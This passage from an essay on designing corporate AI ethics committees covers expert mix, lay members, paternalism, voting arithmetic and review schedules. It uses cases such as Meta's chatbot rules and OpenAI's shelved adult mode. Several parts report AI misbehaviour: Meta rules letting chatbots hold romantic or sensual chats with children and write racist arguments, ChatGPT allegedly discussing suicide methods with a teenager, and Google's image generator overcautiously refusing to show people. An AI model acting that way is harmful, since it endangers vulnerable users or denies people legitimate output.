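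Two rules would help even more. One would let departing members publish their reasons for leaving despite any confidentiality agreement, unless they would reveal genuine trade secrets. The other would have an outside body choose their replacements, so that a company that drove out its critics could not appoint friendlier members.

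## Which experts does a committee need?

The standard advice is to combine people who understand the technology, the law and the product's field with someone experienced in ethical argument. This is sensible, but there is little evidence that committees with this mix make better decisions. At Meta, lawyers, engineers and an ethicist all approved chatbot rules that the company later disowned.

### The standard list and its blind spots

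The guide from Northeastern University, written with the consulting firm Accenture, gives the fullest version of the standard advice and recommends four kinds of expert. Technical experts explain the system to everybody else. Ethical experts clarify the values at stake and bring in similar cases from fields such as public health. Legal experts check that a project complies with the law and point out questions the law doesn't cover. Subject-matter experts know the setting where people will use the product, so a committee reviewing software for social services might include a case worker.

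The guide's sample committee has nine members: a data scientist, a project manager, an ethicist, a social scientist, a subject specialist, a company lawyer, an expert on European data protection law, a consumer advocate and a community representative. The last two would speak for the public.

This is advice rather than evidence. The guide acknowledges that no AI ethics committee yet had a record of success that others could copy, so it borrows from research boards and hospital ethics committees. Schuett and colleagues call the guide the most important earlier work for their purposes, but think it lacks breadth and depth.

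A committee might benefit from a mix of experts. Suppose a phone maker wants to look for early signs of dementia in the way people type, and to advise some users to see a doctor. Of 100,000 older users, 1,000 have early dementia. The software detects 80% of them but flags 5% of the users without dementia. A data scientist could tell the committee that 800 warnings would be right and 4,950 would be wrong, so about 86% of the users warned would not have dementia.

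That figure isn't enough to decide whether the company should launch the feature. A dementia specialist would know whether a false alarm leads to a ten-minute test or to months of worry while the person waits for a scan. Other members would raise different problems, and each might overlook something too. The blind spots in the table are plausible guesses.

| Expert | A question they might ask | What they might miss |
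|---|---|---|
| Engineer or data scientist | How often is the warning wrong, and for which groups? | An accurate warning can still do harm |
| Lawyer | Does the law treat this as a medical device? | Harm that is legal; a company lawyer's client is the company, not the user |
| Privacy or security specialist | Could an insurer or a thief get hold of the results? | Harm that involves no leak; deleting data can also make it harder to check for bias |
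| Ethicist | Do people have a right not to know? | How common a problem is, and what engineers could build instead |
| Social scientist | Will relatives use a warning to take over someone's money? | Deadlines; a good study can take longer than the product's schedule allows |
| Dementia specialist | What can a doctor do for a person who gets a warning? | People who never visit a clinic |

Few technology companies could keep a dementia specialist on a permanent committee. The Northeastern guide therefore suggests consulting outside experts, and makes the committee responsible for recognising when it needs them. That can be difficult, because a committee without a clinician may not realise that a question is clinical.

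### Do ethicists have better moral judgement?

If an ethicist says it would be wrong to look for dementia without people's consent, the other committee members cannot test that judgment the way they could test an engineer's prediction that a system will fail 1% of the time. They may wonder why the ethicist's judgment should count for more than their own opinion.

The argument for moral expertise starts from the practice ethicists get. They spend years learning to find flaws in arguments, know the main objections to most positions, and have time to think about questions that a product manager has to settle quickly. The philosopher Peter Singer defended ethicists on roughly these grounds in 1972. Practice helps in most other subjects, so it would be odd if it didn't make people better at moral questions.

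Sceptics reply that a person can argue well and still reach the wrong conclusion. Ethicists with similar training disagree about basic matters, such as whether good results can justify deceiving someone, so a company could probably find a qualified ethicist to support most of what it wants to sell. Doctors disagree too, but seeing whether patients recover eventually settles many of their disputes. Deference is also a problem because a committee member who votes against a product only to follow the ethicist cannot explain the decision to the developers, who need the reasons to design something better.

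A committee can avoid most of this dispute if it relies on the ethicist for analysis and lets every member judge the conclusion. In the dementia case, an ethicist could separate two questions that colleagues might confuse: whether the company may analyse people's typing without asking them, and whether it should tell them what it finds. The ethicist could also point out that the committee had demanded consent for a similar feature the year before. The Northeastern guide describes much the same role for ethicists.

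Experiments on moral judgement give some support to this modest role. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and other people the same dilemmas in different orders. One dilemma was whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, and another was whether to flip a switch that would send the trolley towards one person instead of five. The order should not matter, but it affected philosophers' answers about as much as other people's, and specialists in ethics did no better.

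*The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) brought together 18 measures of how ethicists behave, such as whether ethics professors vote, pay conference fees and reply to students. Fifteen showed no statistically significant difference from comparison groups. Ethicists answered 62% of emails that appeared to come from students, compared with 59% for other philosophers and 58% for professors in other departments. Ethicists seemed to do worse on one measure, because ethics books were more likely than other philosophy books to be missing from libraries. With 17 of the measures weighted equally, ethicists fell short of the supposed standard 30.1% of the time and other philosophers 31.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

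The ethicists did express stricter opinions. 60% of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of other professors. Yet 37% had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the other professors. Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us* (2019) describes a replication with 417 German-speaking professors, which again found little difference in most kinds of behaviour.

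Returning library books and answering correspondence have little to do with why a company hires an ethicist, and someone can be mediocre at answering correspondence but still be an excellent analyst. None of Schwitzgebel and Rust's measures resembles the pressure to approve a product that a chief executive wants. They acknowledge that they did not measure whether ethicists are better at resisting authority, which would matter far more on a committee. For now, a company has no good reason to assume that its ethicist will resist that pressure better than its lawyer.

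### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, setting out for staff and contractors how the company's chatbots could behave. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to the Reuters story carried by Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. They also allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. They set some limits, including a ban on describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

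Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters sent questions, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt or engage in romantic roleplay with children. Andy Stone, a spokesman, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said that Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He conceded that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to share the updated document.

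The approvals show that involving people with the right job titles was not enough, but not that the experts were incompetent or that expertise is useless. Someone approving a 200-page document might read every example or only the part closest to their own work, and colleagues may have raised objections that do not appear in the final text.

Some of the approvers may also have had experience with a different problem, that of moderating what users post. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School told Reuters that a platform letting a user post troubling material is different from the platform producing it. Meta has spent years deciding what its users may post, and staff used to tolerating a good deal of ugly speech from users might have applied the same standard to the company's own chatbot.

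Messages that came out later suggest that other experts at Meta did see a danger. Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026) reports that New Mexico's attorney general included them in a lawsuit against the company. In January 2024 Meta's head of child safety policy wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic chatbots that portrayed under-18s, and the company's global head of safety agreed that staff should push to block them. That March an employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard" for parental controls, but that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive.

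The state alleges that Zuckerberg rejected the safety staff's recommendations. Meta accuses the state of cherry-picking and says even the selected documents show Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. The filing contains no messages that Zuckerberg wrote. It also concerns the design of companion chatbots and who could use them, so it does not establish who was responsible for the wording that Reuters found.

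If the messages are representative, Meta already employed people who understood the risk to children, and they lost the argument. Another specialist would have made little difference without the power to delay the product. According to Law360's *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears*, a former Meta executive who oversaw responsible innovation similarly testified that Zuckerberg had dismissed her concerns about the harm cosmetic surgery filters could do to teenagers, although she also thought Meta's employees generally meant well.

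Companies could make approvals more informative by asking each expert to record what they checked. A lawyer might approve the sections on medical advice and defamation, while a child safety specialist approved every example involving a child. If nobody had the knowledge to approve a section, the company would see the gap before the rules took effect.

### When the only ethicist leaves

OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, joined the company in August 2025 and left in July 2026. OpenAI did not publicly announce her departure, and the news came out in August in the Financial Times article *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. According to *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure* (Ramesh, 2026), a person familiar with the role told the Financial Times that Bakalar had been the company's only dedicated ethicist and that OpenAI did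 not plan to replace her directly.

OpenAI replied that AI ethics does not belong to one person or team and that several research teams consider it as they build models. That could be better than leaving ethics to a specialist whom engineers rarely meet. But researchers with other duties may have little time for ethics, and OpenAI did not identify anyone who would notice if they stopped considering it. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had also recently left, so there was turnover among the colleagues who might have taken over the work.

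Bakalar worked on model development, relations between people and AI, and debates about machine consciousness. Her departure shows how a company that relies on one specialist can lose its only full-time expert in a subject within a year. Hadley and colleagues' interviewees had the same worry about giving one person the power to approve algorithms. The reports do not say that Bakalar could approve or block products, so her departure is not evidence that OpenAI's reviews became weaker.

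The Northeastern guide's sample committee has only one data scientist, one social scientist and one ethicist, so a single departure could leave it without expertise in one of those fields. A company could appoint a deputy for each role and stagger members' terms so that they do not all leave together. Written reasons for past decisions would also help a new ethicist understand what the previous one had objected to and why.

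### How many members, and in what groups?

Schuett and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that boards with more work should have more members. Larger boards can handle more cases and include a wider range of people, but discussion and agreement are harder. On a smaller board, one member's conflict of interest matters more.

If each committee member independently has a 10% chance of noticing a particular flaw, the chance that at least one notices it is 41% with five members, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty. But members with the same training tend to miss the same things, so a tenth engineer would probably add much less than a first clinician.

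Extra members also produce more false alarms. If approval has to be unanimous and each member independently objects to 5% of harmless projects, a committee of five would block 23% of them and a committee of twenty would block 64%. Discussion should resolve some of those objections, but a large committee that requires unanimity is likely to obstruct a lot of useful work.

In *Getting Specific About Demographic Diversity Variable and Team Performance Relationships* (2011), Bell and colleagues pooled earlier studies of work teams and found that teams with a variety of professional backgrounds performed slightly better.

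The benefit may be limited partly because people fail to mention what only they know. Psychologists have studied this by giving all members of a group some facts in common and each member other facts that nobody else has. The group can find the best option only if its members pool what they know. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups that had to pool their facts were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had every fact. They also mentioned far more of the shared facts than the unshared ones, a gap of two standard deviations.

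A committee of specialists is in much the same position as a group in a laboratory, because the clinician and the security engineer each know things that the others don't. It might do better, since it has more at stake and its members know who the experts are. The chair could ask members to write down their concerns before the meeting and then go through every list, so that an early consensus doesn't keep an important fact from coming up.

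Subcommittees make a large membership easier to manage. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board could have a permanent group for reviewing model releases, or a temporary one for a single issue such as a merger. Small groups decide faster but complicate the board's structure, so Schuett and colleagues expect only larger boards to need them. Board members can also attend a product team's meetings as liaisons, and engineers can join the board's discussions, as they regularly did in working groups of Microsoft's Aether committee.

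A very large company might have several committees for different kinds of work. The Northeastern guide suggests placing another committee above them, perhaps with members from each, to check that they apply the same principles in the same way. Otherwise the answer a product team gets might depend on which committee it asks.

Splitting a committee into small panels can undo the benefit of its mixed membership. A panel of three cannot include all six kinds of expert in the table, and whoever assigns the cases could send a risky medical product to three engineers. Fixed rules would limit that discretion. They could require a clinician on the panel for any product that gives health advice and a child safety specialist for any product that children are likely to use, and let either expert send the case to the full committee.

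## Do non-experts or affected users guard against paternalism?

A committee with an excellent clinician, lawyer and child safety specialist can still forbid something that most adults would choose for themselves. There is little evidence that the usual remedy, adding a user or other non-expert, makes committees less paternalistic. Users may want tighter rules than the experts do, and a lone lay member rarely has the votes or standing to change a decision.

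### When is a restriction paternalistic?

Suppose a video app locks everyone out at midnight because its ethics committee is worried about lost sleep. A nurse finishing a late shift wants to watch for another hour and can't. This is paternalistic because the committee is limiting an adult's choice for their own good without their consent.

A similar rule can have a different justification. If the app locked out only ten-year-olds, it would be protecting children, who are worse than adults at judging long-term harm. If it removed videos that users had secretly filmed in changing rooms, it would be protecting third parties, and the committee would not have to decide what was good for the person filming. If the nurse had switched on the midnight lock to get more sleep, the app would be following the nurse's instructions.

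Philosophers also distinguish soft paternalism, which means stepping in only when someone isn't making a free and informed choice, from hard paternalism. John Stuart Mill's example in *On Liberty* (1859) is a man about to cross a bridge that he does not know is unsafe. A bystander may grab him if there is no time for a warning, because the man does not want to fall into the river. Stopping him even if he knew the danger and wanted to cross anyway would be hard paternalism. If viewers lose track of time because the app hides the clock, soft paternalism supports showing them a clock, but not locking out a nurse who knows how late it is.

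Some restrictions burden one group to protect another. A gambling site's age check keeps children out, but it also turns away adults whom it mistakes for children. If 10 million adults try to use the site and the check wrongly rejects one in 20, 500,000 of them lose access to a legal product. This isn't paternalism, because the check is meant to protect children rather than those adults, but the adults may resent it just as much.

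### The argument for giving users a seat

The case for users on committees goes roughly like this:

1. Experts share training and values that many users do not share.
2. Their work shows them harm more often than enjoyment.
3. They therefore restrict products more than they should.
4. Users know what they value better than anyone else does.
5. So users should sit on the committee.

Members of a profession can have different values from other people. Schwitzgebel and Rust found that ethics professors were much more likely than professors outside philosophy to disapprove of eating meat. A committee of ethicists might therefore disapprove of things the public hardly minds. But many of the ethicists did not disapprove of eating meat, so a company that wants a range of values can get some of that range by choosing experts who disagree with each other.

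It is also plausible that experts overestimate harm. Psychiatrists see people whose romances with chatbots ended in breakdowns, but people who enjoy talking to chatbots have no reason to make an appointment. The committee's incentives also favor caution, because the press may blame it for approving a harmful product, but people rarely complain about an enjoyable one they never saw.

Users have a biased view too. An enthusiastic user has probably met few of the people who came to harm, and those people may be too ill or ashamed to join a committee, or may have died. A company needs good data on many users to find out how common each outcome is, and neither a psychiatrist nor an enthusiast can supply that data from personal experience.

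The claim that experts restrict too much is more convincing for institutional review boards (IRBs) than for companies. Robert Klitzman's *The Ethics Police?*, which draws on interviews with people who run or serve on IRBs, quotes a former chair who respected the researchers but told them they would have to do things "our way". Other chairs thought their power was warranted because they were protecting research subjects. Board members who are confident they are protecting subjects may not ask whether the subjects want that protection.

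However, a company's experts often can't stop a product the way an IRB can stop a study. At Meta, the experts who approved the chatbot rules were too permissive, and the safety staff who asked for stricter limits did not get them. Overcaution is more likely when a restriction does little harm to the business and might prevent a scandal. One example may be Google's decision to stop its image generator from showing any people, which disappointed its own testers.

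Users know best what they enjoy, but they are less reliable at predicting how a product will change them. A lonely man knows that a chatbot comforts him tonight, but he may not foresee that in six months he will have stopped calling his friends, which he might regret.

Even if all four premises were true, adding users would make a committee more permissive only if those users wanted fewer restrictions, and they may not. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) complained that OpenAI had given teenagers protections that it withheld from adults. Elgan is a columnist rather than a typical user, but plenty of parents and worried customers might agree.

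A committee with more lay members might therefore impose stricter rules, and those rules could still be paternalistic. If 70% of users want the midnight lock and the company forces it on everybody, the other 30% lose a choice for their own good, whether psychiatrists or fellow viewers made the decision.

### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI defended its plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT by appealing to adults' freedom, while its council of experts wanted to stop the plan. OpenAI had introduced this external advisory body, the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, on 14 October 2025. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* reports that it had eight members from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. It had no members who were there as ordinary users.

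Hours later Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. Altman said the company wanted to "treat adult users like adults" and was not "the elected moral police of the world". This appeal to freedom may have been sincere, but it also suited the business. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Altman had not warned OpenAI's employees and suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue.

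OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and the members unanimously objected. They argued that AI-written erotica could lead people into unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to reach it. One member feared that ChatGPT could become a "sexy suicide coach", because some users who had grown deeply attached to it had died by suicide. OpenAI had already told the members it planned to go ahead. The Decoder describes the objection both as a vote and as pushback, so it is unclear whether the council formally voted.

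OpenAI's planned "adult mode" would let ChatGPT write erotic text but not make explicit images, audio or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The harder problem was keeping children out. At one point, OpenAI's system for predicting users' ages misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT each week, though not all of them would look for erotica. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof.

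OpenAI first planned to launch adult mode in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, and later that month the Financial Times reported that it had shelved the feature indefinitely. OpenAI told the newspaper that it would first do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. Internally, OpenAI had also discussed scrapping the project, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*.

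The council was one of several groups with doubts. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that engineers struggled to make models produce explicit text safely, because training data with sexual content also led to scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Some employees could not see how the work fit OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

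Nobody outside the company can tell how much the council contributed. OpenAI kept working on the feature for about two months after the council objected, so the objection was evidently not enough by itself. The Next Web suggests investors may have been decisive. But investors and employees may have taken the risk more seriously because eight specialists had warned about it, especially once the warning reached the press. Minutes of the meetings where executives decided to shelve the feature might settle the question, if OpenAI released them.

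### Was the council paternalistic?

The case for adult mode starts from the fact that adults can already buy erotic novels. Written erotica made with a chatbot involves no performers, and users who find it distasteful can ignore it. Smaller and less scrutinised companies already sell similar products, so a ban at OpenAI may send its users to services with weaker safeguards. Nobody had shown that erotic chats would harm most adults who used them.

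A chatbot differs from a novel because it replies, adapts to the reader and is available all night. That could make it far more absorbing, and the people most drawn to it may be the least able to stop. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. The case was not about erotica, but it helps explain why the council worried about users becoming attached to a product that already had trouble handling people in crisis.

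The council's worry about minors was not paternalistic towards adults. Even someone who thinks adults should read whatever they like has good reason to delay a launch if the age check misses 12% of children. Acting on the council's other worry, about dependence, would limit adults' choices for their own good. The case for doing so is most convincing as soft paternalism, which would protect people who are losing control of their use. It supports measures such as letting users set their own time limits, or ending erotic chats when someone appears to be in distress. A ban for every adult would need evidence that serious dependence was common or that narrower safeguards failed.

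The council's unanimous objection to adult mode probably did not come from a general dislike of technology. At least one member, the Oxford psychologist Andrew Przybylski, is a prominent sceptic about screen-time fears, known for research that found only a very small link between teenagers' use of digital technology and their well-being.

A user on OpenAI's council might have spoken up for adults who wanted the feature. But OpenAI was already prepared to override the council's eight experts, so a ninth member who favoured the feature would mainly have given the company a supporter to quote. A user member can correct an overcautious council only if the company listens to the council.

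By June 2026, OpenAI's page about the council listed six members and no longer included Przybylski or Sara Johansen of Stanford, though it still carried its original date of October 2025. OpenAI gives no reason there for the change. The two may have left over adult mode, for personal reasons or because their terms had ended, so nothing about the dispute can be inferred from their absence.

In August 2026 OpenAI separated teenagers from adults more clearly. It now automatically gives users who say they are 13 to 17, and anyone its system estimates to be under 18, a version with tighter limits and more frequent break reminders, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, argued that without a safe space teenagers would go to "a less safe model experience". Her argument resembles the one for letting adults get erotica from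 OpenAI rather than elsewhere.

*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported in October that Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates media for families, had tested the teenage version extensively and found that it failed in five key areas. Adult mode still had no launch date in early September, and ChatGPT's existing limits on erotic content remained in force, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

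### What lay members do on research boards

Medical research has much more experience with lay members, because American rules have long required every institutional review board (IRB) to include a non-scientist and an unaffiliated member. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) found 38 studies of who sits on such boards around the world and what they know, including 16 from the United States. Most were surveys and interviews, and the studies ranged from 19 to more than 2,000 participants. They contained little evidence about which mix of members makes a board most effective.

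Lay members tend to concentrate on the consent form, the document that tells people what a study involves, and rely on the scientists to judge the rest of the plan. A volunteer who can't understand the form can't make a real choice, so a lay member who gets a confusing paragraph rewritten protects volunteers' freedom to decide. One board member Klitzman interviewed was "amazed" at how many consent forms the board sent back.

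But a paternalistic board does most of its damage through other decisions, such as refusing to let pregnant women join a trial or ruling that no sensible person would accept a certain risk. If lay members leave those decisions to the scientists, they take no part where they could do most to defend a volunteer's right to choose.

Studies differ on how boards treat non-expert members. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* describes a study of 28 non-scientists on the 14 boards of the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency. These non-scientists reported that they contributed actively and that colleagues listened to them. But studies at academic health centres, including one by Sengupta and Lo in 2003, found that members felt ill prepared to contribute and did not feel respected.

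The chair's manner or the training that members received might explain the difference. In both cases the evidence is how members felt, which doesn't show whether they influenced decisions. A board could listen carefully to its lay member and still approve what it would have approved anyway. To measure influence, researchers would have to record each member's view before the discussion and compare it with the decision.

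Some members don't know whom they are supposed to represent. Tumilty and colleagues cite a 1986 survey in which non-scientists and unaffiliated members ranked representing participants fairly low among their responsibilities. In a British study, some board members could not clearly say whether they were "expert" or "lay". Most non-scientists saw their role as giving an ordinary person's view rather than speaking for patients or a particular community.

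An unaffiliated member may not be a layperson. In *Community Member's Perspective*, Butcher (2020) describes joining the board of Ochsner, a health system in Louisiana, to represent the public. Butcher is a retired professor of medicine with more than 50 years in research and 25 years on IRBs, and had worked at Ochsner for a time after Hurricane Katrina. Such a member can question the scientists on equal terms, which many lay members can't, but someone with the same career as the other members is unlikely to bring very different values.

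Members' confidence seems to depend partly on how a board describes their role. One study in the review compared non-scientists on ethics boards with members of community advisory boards, which advise researchers on behalf of local people. The non-scientists felt they lacked expertise, while the community advisers saw themselves as experts on their own community and experiences. A technology company could therefore recruit a blind customer as an expert on using its app with a screen reader, rather than as "the non-expert". That member would have something specific to contribute and less reason to defer.

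### How much is one vote worth?

A lone outsider can also find it hard to speak up. *Open Transparent Communication about Animals in Laboratories* warns of a high potential for intimidation when one person is both the only non-scientist and the only public member of a committee on animal research. It recommends giving community members a fixed share of the seats, as some countries do, instead of requiring "at least one" such member.

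Arithmetic supports that advice. On a committee of seven that decides by majority vote, a single lay member changes the result only when the other six split three to three. If each of the six votes independently and is equally likely to say yes or no, 20 of the 64 possible combinations of votes are ties, so the lay member decides 31% of cases.

Experts with similar training will rarely split so evenly. If each has a 90% chance of voting the same way, the probability of a tie is 20 × 0.9³ × 0.1³, or about 1.5%. On a committee that decides 100 cases a year, the lay member's vote would matter once or twice.

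Extra lay members help more than their numbers suggest if they vote together:

| Lay members out of seven | Share of cases they decide if the experts are evenly divided | Share if each expert leans 90% one way |
|---|---|---|
| One | 31% | 1.5% |
| Two | 63% | 8% |
| Three | 88% | 34% |

These figures are only a rough guide. Lay members might disagree with each other, and experts who have discussed a case are likely to converge, which would make close votes rarer. But a lay member can change minds without casting the deciding vote. For example, one who asks why the app assumes that every user has a fixed address may quickly persuade six experts.

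Requiring a unanimous vote for approval would let a lay member veto a product that everyone else would allow, but would not help them release a product that the experts had blocked. To guard against paternalism, lay members would need power over refusals. For instance, two of them might be able to send any restriction on adults back for a second review, with fresh evidence about what users want.

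### What technology companies have tried

Companies seem to prefer asking people for their opinions over giving them any power. For *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London interviewed 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023 about public participation in commercial AI labs. Nine worked at AI companies and three were specialists in the subject. The approaches the interviewees described gave participants no power to make decisions and had little lasting effect on the labs.

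Interviewees mentioned consulting people outside the company more than any other method, but the people consulted were generally experts in a field. Two interviewees said that companies often assembled subject experts in place of lay people. A company can therefore say it has consulted widely without hearing from anyone who uses the product.

Companies also did not always accept the answers participants gave. One interviewee recalled a project whose staff were told to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants. The same person said earlier work at the company had reached the point of "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine". In that earlier work, a few people's approval served as evidence that the whole product was fair, and a single lay member's vote on an ethics committee might be used in the same way.

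Some failures had practical causes. Participation took time and money, many staff had no training in working with community groups, and organising it was often nobody's job. One company brought members of the public together to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general, but the discussion lacked focus and the company did not think it had a useful effect. Another interviewee said people gave much clearer feedback about a specific product. A committee would probably learn more by asking users whether a chatbot should remember their health problems than by asking what they think of AI.

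Groves and colleagues interviewed a small sample that leaned towards people already interested in participation. They sent 47 personal invitations, and some people declined because of burnout. Since even enthusiasts could describe few projects, the researchers thought little participation was happening. Interviewees may not have mentioned confidential work, and the interviews are nearly four years old.

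OpenAI has documented some changes that followed outside advice, but the advice came from experts. OpenAI says members of its well-being council helped it choose which parental controls to build first and shaped the tone of the messages that tell parents their teenager may be in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%. This figure does not separate the experts' contribution from the engineers'.

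These changes also served an aim the company already had. OpenAI readily took advice on how to word a warning to parents, but when the same council advised against launching a product that OpenAI expected to increase revenue, the company initially continued with its plans. Advice from user groups would probably also be accepted more readily when it didn't threaten expected revenue.

Affected people have had a clearer influence in some medical trials. *Community-informed trial design and implementation to optimize recruitment and retention* describes advisory boards for trials in Uganda on rheumatic heart disease, which damages the heart's valves. The boards included local leaders and people who had lived with the disease. Their advice led researchers to expand radio announcements, reword the messages sent home to parents and add clinical demonstrations for caregivers. All three changes helped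 explain the trials to families and recruit participants, so the boards and the researchers had little reason to disagree.

Companies have set up groups for young people, such as Microsoft's youth council, and for citizens. Groves and colleagues mention that DeepMind ran a citizens' jury on algorithmic decisions with the Royal Society of Arts, a British charity, and that Meta held assemblies on climate misinformation with the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company. They do not describe any product that changed as a result of either. A company could show that such groups matter by publishing every recommendation, including those it rejected, with its response.

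### Seats, panels, surveys and appeals

A seat on the committee is one way to find out what users want, but a poor way to represent them. Suppose 70% of users want a feature and the rest oppose it. One user picked at random has a 30% chance of opposing it. With 25 users picked at random, the chance that most oppose it is less than 2%. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen users would usually come within about three percentage points of the true figure.

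| Method | What it adds | Main weakness | Possible use for adult mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee seat | Early access to plans and a chance to question staff | One person cannot represent millions | A user asks why every adult should face the same limit |
| User panel | Time to learn about a product and discuss trade-offs | The company chooses the question and may ignore the answer | Adults with good and bad experiences of companion chatbots compare safeguards |
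| Survey | A reliable count of what many people want | Quick answers to questions people may not have considered | Measures how many adults want erotica and how many want to block it |
| Appeals | Evidence about mistakes in real cases | Comes after the decision; many people never appeal | Adults challenge a system that has taken them for teenagers |

For most restrictions on adults, a company would do well to run a survey and then a panel. The survey would show whether the committee had misjudged what people want, and the panel could explain why. For example, users who would refuse a feature might accept it with a time limit, which a yes-or-no question would not reveal. The panel should include people who stopped using similar products after a bad experience, since recruiting only current users will miss them.

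Members also need to feel safe when they criticise the company. *Reframing advisory as leadership to promote equity in trauma-informed community-engaged research* describes a paid board of people who used health and social services in Yolo County, California. Members worried that negative comments could affect their care, so a community specialist ran the meetings, and members could decline any request without giving a reason. The board had final approval of educational materials, which is more authority than the labs in Groves and colleagues' study gave participants. A video creator who earns a living on a platform might similarly fear criticising it, and an outside organiser could pass on the criticism anonymously.

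Appeals are particularly useful for finding restrictions that are too broad. If 1,000 adults challenge an age check and 900 win, the company has good reason to think the check is too strict. But people can only appeal restrictions they notice, so they can't appeal when a committee blocks a feature before the public hears of it. Surveys and panels have to cover those cases.

Often the company doesn't need one rule for everybody. It could offer adults the limits Elgan wants as optional settings, so that people who find a chatbot too absorbing could turn on its teenage protections. The settings would not help people who can't recognise that they have a problem, and they would do little for children who get past an age check. A committee would still have to decide on protections for both groups, but it could let most other adults choose for themselves.

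## How often, and how early, should a committee review products?

A committee should first review a risky product while the team can still change the design, and respond before the team has moved on. How many meetings this takes depends on how the committee sorts and divides its work. Nobody has shown that any particular schedule makes an ethics committee more effective.

"Meeting frequency" is used to cover three different things: how many proposals the committee examines, how long each one waits, and whether the answer comes in time to affect the product. More meetings can improve one without improving the others.

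### What a quarterly committee can get through

Suppose a company's committee meets every quarter for three hours and spends 30 minutes on each proposal. It gets through six proposals at a meeting, or 24 a year. If product teams submit 120 a year at an even pace, the committee reviews a fifth of them. The other 96 join a growing queue or go ahead without review. Even a proposal that gets onto the next agenda waits six and a half weeks on average, which is half the gap between meetings.

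| Arrangement | Proposals reviewed a year | Average wait for a proposal taken at the next opportunity | Time per member a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full committee, every quarter, three hours | 24 | 6.5 weeks | 12 hours |
| Full committee, every month, one hour | 24 | About 2 weeks | 12 hours |
| Full committee, every month, three hours | 72 | About 2 weeks | 36 hours |
| Three subcommittees of four, every quarter, three hours | 72 | 6.5 weeks | 12 hours |
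| Written review: three members spend an hour each and reply within a week | 120 | Up to 1 week | 30 hours |
| Triage, then full committee every quarter, three hours | 120 (24 by the committee, 96 by one employee) | 6.5 weeks for the 24 riskiest, a few days for the rest | 12 hours |
| Triage, then full committee every month, one hour | 120 (24 by the committee, 96 by one employee) | About 2 weeks for the 24 riskiest, a few days for the rest | 12 hours |

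Meeting monthly for an hour instead of quarterly for three cuts the wait by two-thirds, but the committee still reviews only 24 proposals. Subcommittees triple that number but don't shorten the wait, and each group has less of the committee's expertise. Written review is quick and covers every proposal, but it takes more of each member's time and gives members less chance to pool what they know.

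When a committee uses triage and meets quarterly, the riskiest proposals wait longest. Monthly meetings largely fix this without taking more of the members' time. The company would still need to leave spare time on the agenda, because two proposals a month would exactly fill a one-hour meeting and real proposals arrive in bursts.

The employee who does the triage can also make mistakes. If they wrongly clear five risky proposals among the 96, the committee never hears of them. Reviewing 20 of the cleared proposals at random would give the committee about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the five. At the usual 30 minutes each, this would take ten hours, nearly as long as the committee's meetings for the whole year, so a subcommittee could do it.

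### Triage at large companies

A very large company has to triage products for committee review. At 30 minutes each, Microsoft's nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews in a year would fill more than 400 three-hour meetings, and its 450 reviews of sensitive uses would fill another 75.

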